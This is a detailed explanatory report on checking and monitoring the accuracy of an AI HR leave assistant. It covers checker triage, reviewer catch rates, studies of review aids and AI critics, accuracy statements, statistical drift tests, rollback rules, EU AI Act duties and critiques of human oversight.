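If HR officers read the 3,240 flagged answers and catch 60% of the errors in them, they correct 216 of the 400 total errors and leave 184. The same number of answers chosen at random would contain only about 130 errors, so officers with the same catch rate would correct 78 and leave 322.

| What officers read | Readings | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
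| A random 3,240 answers | 3,240 | 78 | 322 |
| The flagged answers | 3,240 | 216 | 184 |
| The flagged answers, twice, by different officers | 6,480 | 302 | 98 |
| Every answer once | 10,000 | 240 | 160 |

Reading every answer takes three times as much work as reading the flagged ones and catches only 24 more errors. A second reading of the flagged answers does much better, although the figure of 302 is optimistic because it is based on the second officer catching 60% of the errors the first one missed, and those are probably harder to see.

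Most of the room for improvement is in the officers' review of flagged answers. Of the 184 errors left after one reading of those answers, 144 are in answers that an officer read and approved. A checker that flagged every ungrounded answer would still leave 160 errors if officers kept catching 60% of the errors they read. Raising that catch rate to 80% with the current checker would leave 112.

Triage has also worked in a real test. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI model and paid online raters judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of several raters was right 80.6% of the time. The AI's confidence, measured by how often repeated runs agreed, was 62% or lower for 280 sentences. On those, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the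 raters' verdicts for the 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

When the raters could also see search results and quotations that the AI had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. The raters had more practice by then, so this evidence may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they reported results on, which probably makes both accuracy figures slightly too high.

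### Auditing the unflagged answers

If officers read only flagged answers, the company in the example would not know that 40 errors went unflagged. Suppose it switches to a model whose mistakes are more convincing, and the checker's catch rate falls from 90% to 50%. Officers now receive 3,080 flagged answers and find 120 errors instead of 216. Another 200 ungrounded answers reach employees without an officer reading them, yet the assistant appears to have improved because officers find fewer errors.

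A random audit of the unflagged answers would help show whether the checker has got worse. If officers read 300 of them and catch 60% of the errors, they should find about one error while the checker is working and about five after it gets worse. Changing the flagging threshold would change which answers are flagged, but the company would still need the audit to estimate how many errors are in the rest.

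The audit can also find errors that a grounding check isn't designed to catch, such as rules copied from the old handbook, if the officers compare the answers with the current handbook.

### Quotations and explanations

An officer who opens a flagged answer could see the answer alone, the handbook passage beside it, or an AI's explanation of whether the answer is right. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* compared similar options for people checking factual claims. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) gives their accuracy separately for claims that ChatGPT explained correctly and incorrectly:

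| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

A company that chooses its review screen by average accuracy could pick the one that lets more errors through. If ChatGPT were right about 96% of claims and these rates still held, people with explanations would be right 85% of the time and people with passages 78%. But people with explanations would catch only 35% of ChatGPT's errors, compared with 54% for people with passages.

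Jain and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested nine versions of their AI assistant on the sentences where it was least confident. Showing its reasoning and verdict helped raters when the verdict was right but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Only the version that showed search results with quotations helped raters when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. With that version, raters' accuracy rose from 71% to 79% where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 64%, compared with 61.5% for raters without help.

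The quotation's position also matters. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence in the same window as an AI's fact-checking verdict, because people in earlier work had clicked on source links only 22% to 28% of the time. Their 208 participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful item on the screen, but they used it less when a written explanation was also shown. What participants said they found useful may differ from what would help them catch errors. Still, these results are a reason to put the handbook sentence next to the claim and leave the AI's argument off the screen, at least until the officer has read the rule.

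### Links on each value

A more precise aid links each number to its source. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote summaries of basketball games in which every statistic pointed to a cell in the source table, and readers could hover over a number to see where it came from. The researchers then put errors into some summaries by replacing a statistic with another of similar value, and 60 people judged summaries with and without the links.

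People took 20% less time with the links and felt 5% more confident, but they were no better at finding the errors. This may be partly because the researchers made each wrong number match the cell it linked to, but the cell held the wrong statistic. In the leave assistant, the equivalent would be "five days" linked to a real "five days" in the rule on training leave. To catch this error, the officer would have to read the heading as well as the number.

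Links like these can still increase the total number of errors caught, because officers who need 20% less time per answer can check a quarter more answers in the same hours. This works only if they still catch the same share of errors, and with some aids that share falls. *HoT* (2025) tested highlighting that connects facts in a question to the places where a model's answer uses them. Readers with highlights needed nearly 25% less time and recognised more of the correct answers (84% compared with 79%). But they recognised only 55% of the wrong ones, fewer than readers without highlights did, apparently because the highlighting made answers look checked.

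Ordinary citations can have that effect too. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them chosen at random. Citations raised trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though they may have checked because they already had doubts.

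### Confidence labels and source icons

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) tested simpler signals on a much larger group. The study included interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 US users of AI and an experiment with 5,151 more. Each participant in the experiment saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure medicine. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

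Some screenshots had no signal. Others had a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, or source icons with a sentence about how well the sources agreed. The signals had small effects on trust. Perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between any two versions once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. After participants learned whether the answer was right, the signals no longer had a significant effect on trust.

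More worryingly, before that point participants rated right answers only slightly higher for accuracy than wrong ones, with averages of 3.78 and 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence signal, answers marked high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low confidence averaged 3.62. Marking an answer high rather than low confidence therefore raised its rating about as much as being right did.

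The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, so the experiment can't show whether an accurate signal would help people find errors. Participants saw the answer in a screenshot, so they couldn't open its sources, and they didn't have to act on it. The results show what people take from a signal at first sight, and many employees would probably read one that quickly.

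Percentages may also mislead reviewers because people interpret them differently. In the interviews, some people took the number as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked the answer. An officer who thinks "85%" means this has a reason to check less.

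### AI critics

An AI critic gives the officer specific objections, such as "the handbook requires a manager's approval, and the answer leaves this out", rather than a score. OpenAI trained one, called CriticGPT, to review computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested it on code written by ChatGPT, into which paid contractors had inserted subtle bugs. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, although they had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review.

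CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than contractors working without it. In a test on bugs that people had already found in ChatGPT's code, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false problems, though still more than contractors without help. They often kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own. Reviewing this way removes some of the critic's false alarms but does little to catch the bugs it missed.

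CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a person had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, people who read its criticism substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. In a separate check without criticisms, a second person rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged. It would have found more bad answers than a plain second reading only if it flagged more than a quarter of the answers it reviewed.

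Newer models have been tested on harder material. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from three AI models.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
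|---|---:|---:|
| Best-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human did, but more of their correct ones were significant. GPT-5.2's lead in the last column would be unlikely to arise by chance. However, it depends heavily on what counts as significant, and two scientists judging the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time. The AI models were also limited to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine and could include minor ones.

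The best argument for adding a critic is that about 26% of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of those were correct. The false alarms often followed a pattern, such as saying that something was missing when the paper contained it. A critic checking the leave assistant might object that an answer omits the approval rule when the rule is in the next sentence. An officer can dismiss that objection in seconds, but an objection about how the rule applies to part-time staff could take much longer.

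Adding more AI critics helps less than expected because their findings overlap. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a human reviewer made, roughly as many as another human did. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%, but would have raised 61% if each had found 27% independently. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that combining people and AI can beat either alone only if some of their errors don't overlap. A critic built on the same model as the leave assistant, and given the same old handbook, may make most of the same mistakes.

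The company can use its own figures to compare extra catches with false alarms. Suppose a critic increases the officers' catch rate on the 360 flagged errors from 60% to 75%, or 54 more errors, but also raises false objections to 10% of the 2,880 good answers, or 288 of them. Checking those objections takes 24 hours at five minutes each. If officers wrongly accept one in twenty, they also turn about 14 good answers into bad ones, so the net gain is about 40. The critic is still worthwhile at that rate, but it wouldn't be if officers accepted one false objection in five, because they would spoil about 58 good answers to catch 54 more errors.

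### Judging before seeing the draft

Officers could also decide on their own answer before seeing the assistant's draft. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which it reduced people's reliance on wrong advice.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some reason to show reviewers an AI's top two answers when its confidence is low. The study tested this on 122 low-confidence questions. Seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI got right. On the 76 it got wrong, people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Their accuracy on those questions didn't clearly improve, but it didn't fall either, so many of them would presumably have been wrong anyway.

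People who make a judgment before seeing the AI's answer can still be misled by a persuasive one. The dermatology physicians described earlier and the freelancers studied by Recchia and colleagues gave their judgment first, yet the AI's wrong answers influenced them. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so the experiments can't show how much worse that would have been.

In a chat version of Recchia and colleagues' experiment, some participants asked the model for definitions and specific facts before asking for its answer. They felt that this stopped a false answer from influencing them, but the effect was not measured.

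For the leave assistant, the officer would read the question, find the rule and note the limit and any conditions before the screen showed the draft. This should help most with omissions, because an officer who has written down "manager's approval" will know to look for it in the draft. But the officer would also be doing most of the work of answering the question, so the company might keep this method for answers where a mistake would be serious.

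### The cost of review

At four minutes per answer, roughly the pace of Jain and colleagues' raters on the harder sentences, reading the 3,240 flagged answers takes 216 hours, or one hour per error caught. Reading the other 6,760 would take about 450 hours and catch 24 more errors, or nearly 19 hours per error.

Reviewing a draft can also take more work than the draft saves. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared AI drafts of replies to patients' messages with replies written by clinicians. An automatic judge estimated how much a clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into their own reply. Among the commercial models, the best drafts contained 43% of what the clinician's reply said, but only 20% of the draft's content belonged in that reply. Combining the two figures gave a score of 0.26, which the researchers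 interpret as 26% less editing.

Using another clinician's reply as the draft would have reduced editing by only 24%. So the low score partly reflects differences between clinicians, who might happily send a draft they would have written differently. The score also counts deleting a sentence as the same amount of work as writing one, and the study didn't measure time.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a July 2026 account of the study, warns that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies. Co-author Tim Burdick, a family physician, thinks the danger point is when around 75% of the message needs editing, and guesses that drafts become clearly useful when less than 30% does. Physicians he works with say drafts save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. These are informed guesses, and the team plans to measure editing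 time next. If the best drafts remove only 26% of the editing, they may be close to Burdick's danger point.

#### When to write from scratch

Suppose an HR officer needs three minutes to write a reply, two minutes to check a draft, and four more to repair a bad one. If a share q of drafts need repair, the average time per reply is 2 + 4q minutes, so drafts save time only if fewer than a quarter need repair. An officer who skips the check will appear to save much more time, which is one reason to measure errors and time together.

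Writing from scratch is also better when the right reply is a question. In one example from the Dartmouth study, a 32-year-old woman taking a reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but small models without special prompting or training did so in only 2% of drafts. Similarly, an officer editing a fluent answer about carry-over may not think to ask which office the employee works in.

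HR can write one answer to each very common question and reuse it. If a tenth of the 10,000 questions are about ordinary carry-over, one paragraph that HR has checked against the current handbook could replace 1,000 generated answers. Officers would then need to check that the system used the paragraph for the right questions, and to update it when the rule changes.

### Checking the reviewers

An aid that works at launch may stop working as officers gain experience. By the third round of tests by Jain and colleagues, the accuracy of raters without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard ones, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than raters without help. The company could keep testing its own aids by hiding them on a random share of answers and comparing the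 share of planted errors that officers catch with and without them.

A second officer should also reread some of the answers that the first one approved, without seeing the first officer's verdict. In the triage example, officers approve 3,024 flagged answers, of which 144 are wrong. A random sample of 300 of those would contain about 14 errors, compared with about two in 300 unflagged answers. The company needs the first sample to test its officers and the second to test its checker.

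## Stating and maintaining an accuracy claim

Once the company has tested its checker and its officers, it can tell employees how far to rely on the leave assistant. Suppliers often describe such products with a phrase like "98% accurate, human reviewed". A fuller statement could read:

> Between 1 September and 30 November 2026, the leave assistant drafted 12,000 answers to questions from UK employees, using one model version and the January 2026 handbook. Two HR officers separately checked a random 1,000 drafts, settled their disagreements and found 30 wrong. A draft was wrong if it made a false statement or one the handbook didn't support, or if it left out a condition the employee needed. An automatic checker screened every draft. Of the 1,000 labelled drafts, it flagged 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. From the labels and the checker together, HR estimates that 3.0%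 of all drafts were wrong (95% interval 2.0% to 4.0%). Officers read the flagged drafts, about 12% of the total, before employees saw them. In a test, officers caught 60 of 100 planted errors. HR therefore estimates that about 1.7% of the answers employees received were wrong (roughly 1% to 2.5%). These figures exclude the Dublin office, answers based on web pages, and December, when employees ask most about carry-over. They also exclude any error that both officers overlooked.

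| Part of the statement | What "98% accurate, human reviewed" leaves open |
|---|---|
| Population and dates | Whether the 98% comes from real questions or a public benchmark, and from which model |
| Number of answers | 49 right out of 50 is also 98%, but the true rate could then be as low as about 90% |
| Definition of an error | Whether the 98% counts claims or whole answers, and whether "The limit is five days" passes |
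| Checker and its error rates | Whether a person or a program judged the answers, and how often it was wrong |
| Corrected estimate and interval | Whether 98% is a raw pass rate |
| Reviewers' catch rate | How many answers a person read, and how many errors got past that person |
| Exclusions | Which employees and questions the figure doesn't describe |

The short claim is true of this assistant, since about 98.3% of the answers employees received were right. It could also be true of an assistant whose checker passed 98% of claims against an outdated handbook while an officer skimmed the answers for tone, and an employee can't tell the two assistants apart.

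The 3.0% comes from PPI++, which adjusts the human result using the checker's verdicts on the unlabelled drafts. The adjustment is tiny because the checker flagged similar shares of the labelled and unlabelled drafts, 11.8% and 12.0%. PPI++ narrows the margin only from 1.1 points to 1.0. With errors this rare, the checker is far more useful for choosing which drafts officers read than for measuring accuracy.

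The 1.7% is 3.0% × (1 − 0.7 × 0.6), because officers can catch only errors in the drafts they see. This calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. HR could avoid that assumption by labelling a random sample of the answers employees received.

### Monitoring after release

The statement describes three months that are over. To check whether it still holds, HR can draw 300 drafts at random each month and label them by the same definition. The sample should stay the same size in busy months, and nobody should swap out a difficult answer.

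Complaints can reveal errors too rare to show up among 300 answers, such as one that affects only staff back from parental leave. They often come late, since an employee who gets a wrong answer in December may not find out until March. But if an officer traces even one complaint to an outdated page, the company can search its provenance records for every other answer that used that page and write to the employees concerned.

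Any change to the model, prompt or documents calls for repeating the full test before release, even if the change looks harmless, such as a prompt that asks for shorter answers. A new handbook makes some of HR's expected answers wrong, so HR has to update those first. Repeating the test on a schedule is also worthwhile, in case the supplier changes the model without saying so.

### Is a rise from 3% to 5% more than chance?

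Suppose HR finds 15 wrong drafts among January's 300, or 5%, compared with 30 among the original 1,000, or 3%. A standard test divides the difference by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes, and p is the error rate in both samples combined, 45 out of 1,300, or 3.5%. The result is 0.02 / 0.012, or about 1.7. If the true rate hadn't changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 10% of the time. The difference is therefore not enough to show that the assistant has got worse, but it is still a reason for concern.

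HR therefore labels 1,000 new drafts. It leaves out the first 300 because their poor results prompted the investigation. If 50 of the new drafts are wrong, the rate is again 5%, but z is now 0.02 / 0.0088, or 2.3. Chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time, so the rise is probably real. The 95% interval for the increase is still wide, from 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

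With two samples of 1,000 answers, a true rise from 3% to 5% would push z above the usual cut-off of 1.96 only about 63% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,500 answers in each sample.

A real rise in the error rate also doesn't show that the model caused it. Employees may be asking harder questions, as they do when carry-over season begins. HR should compare error rates separately for carry-over and for other subjects before attributing the rise to an update.

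When the company is testing an update, it can detect a difference with fewer answers by giving both versions the same questions. Suppose the old version gets 15 of 500 wrong and the new one gets 25 wrong, again 3% and 5%. The new version fails 13 questions that the old one got right, and the reverse happens on three. If the versions were equally good, each of those 16 differences would be equally likely to favor either version, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur about 2% of the time. If each version had instead answered a different set of 500 questions, with the same error rates, the figure would be 11%.

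### When to stop or roll back

The company should write its rule before launch, when nobody has to defend a bad month.

| What HR finds | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 15 or more wrong drafts in the monthly 300 | Labels a fresh 1,000 |
| A fresh sample with z above 1.96 | Returns to the last version that passed, unless the questions explain the rise |
| A wrong rule that could cost employees leave or pay | Switches off answers on that subject the same day and warns those who received one |
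| An update that does clearly worse on the same questions | Keeps the old version |

An assistant with a steady error rate of 3% would set off the first trigger in about 4% of months, giving a 38% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Each false alarm would take about 67 hours of labelling at four minutes per answer. A stricter trigger would save some of that time but miss more real problems. At a true error rate of 5%, even the first trigger would go off in only a little over half of months.

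Rolling back should restore the earlier model and prompt but keep the current handbook, or the ten-day rule may return. If the supplier has withdrawn the earlier model, the company may have to switch the assistant off and send questions to HR. One named person needs the authority to do that without waiting for a meeting.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of these practices legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes two groups of high-risk systems: stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services (Annex III), and AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I). A leave assistant that only explains the handbook is probably in neither group, because it makes no decisions about people.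 One that approved or refused leave might fall under Annex III.

**Logging.** The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and follow its operation in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and these include the identity of the people who verified a match. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from how people divided the work and exercised oversight. The review entry in the leave assistant's provenance record would fill part of that gap.

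The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the level and the metrics in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum percentage. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, which reproduces an explanatory passage of the EU AI Act, urges providers to keep this information "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements". Stating "98% accurate" without further explanation would be hard to reconcile with that. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist, also calls for a system that alerts people when performance drops.

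The detailed method for measuring accuracy is still missing. A guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, names prEN 18229-2, a draft European standard on accuracy and robustness. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the only harmonised standard published so far covers quality management.

**Human oversight.** The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, given how the physicians in Pakistan fared despite their training. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Article 14 also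 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

None of these three duties applies yet. The Act originally applied them from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

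### Court rules on AI-assisted filings

Some US courts already have rules in force. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) changed the rules so that, from 15 June, anyone who signs a court document represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". This applies to lawyers and people representing themselves, whether or not anyone used AI. Courts may impose penalties for a false representation, including a reprimand, costs or dismissal of the case.

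Signers vouch for the grounds of their argument only "to the best of" their knowledge, but their promise about citations is unqualified. A lawyer who carefully checked 40 citations but missed one invented case has still made a false representation, although the judge can decide not to impose a penalty.

New York's rule, in force since 1 June, sets out the checking required as well as the result. The New York Unified Court System's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System Has* (2026) explains that lawyers may use AI without disclosing it but must "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated material. Florida now bars its courts from adding their own AI disclosure requirements. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California's *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025) instead announces a disclosure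 and certification form. Disclosure may help a judge decide which filings to check more closely, but a filing that discloses AI use can still contain false citations.

### Green's objection to human oversight

A competent person can look up a case, but Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, argues that many policies call for oversight that people can't reliably provide. Green's (2021) survey of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms also found that the promise of oversight makes flawed algorithms seem safe to use. It lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability while the blame shifts to the people operating the algorithms.

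Later comments support this. In a 2025 interview summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green pointed out that overseers have many cases and little time. The economist Johannes Walter, quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

Oversight could make things worse if it leads a company to accept a higher error rate. Suppose that without reviewers, the company would launch the leave assistant only if at most 2% of its answers were wrong. Because officers will read every answer, it accepts 5% instead. If the officers catch a third of the errors, about 3.3% of answers are still wrong, so employees are worse off than if the company had never relied on review. The officers would have to catch 60% of the errors to bring the rate down to 2%.

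The best reply is that imperfect review still removes errors, and that catch rates can be measured and improved. In the model statement, officers who miss 40% of the errors they read still reduce the error rate from 3.0% to 1.7%. Dropping the review would help employees only if the company then insisted on a much better assistant. This reply is more convincing for narrow checks that people do well than for broad instructions to "oversee" a system.

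Green proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both for public review and approval. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do when that evidence is missing. Green would keep the algorithm out of use, while a defender of current rules would allow it with a reviewer who might help. The arithmetic supports Green's position wherever the promise of review has persuaded someone to accept a worse system, though nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

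Measuring the catch rate wouldn't settle who is to blame. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* warns that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and an employer controls much of their training and incentives. If an employee loses five days because of the old handbook, the review record will show which officer approved the answer. The company should also record who left that edition in the collection and who decided that four minutes was enough to check an answer.
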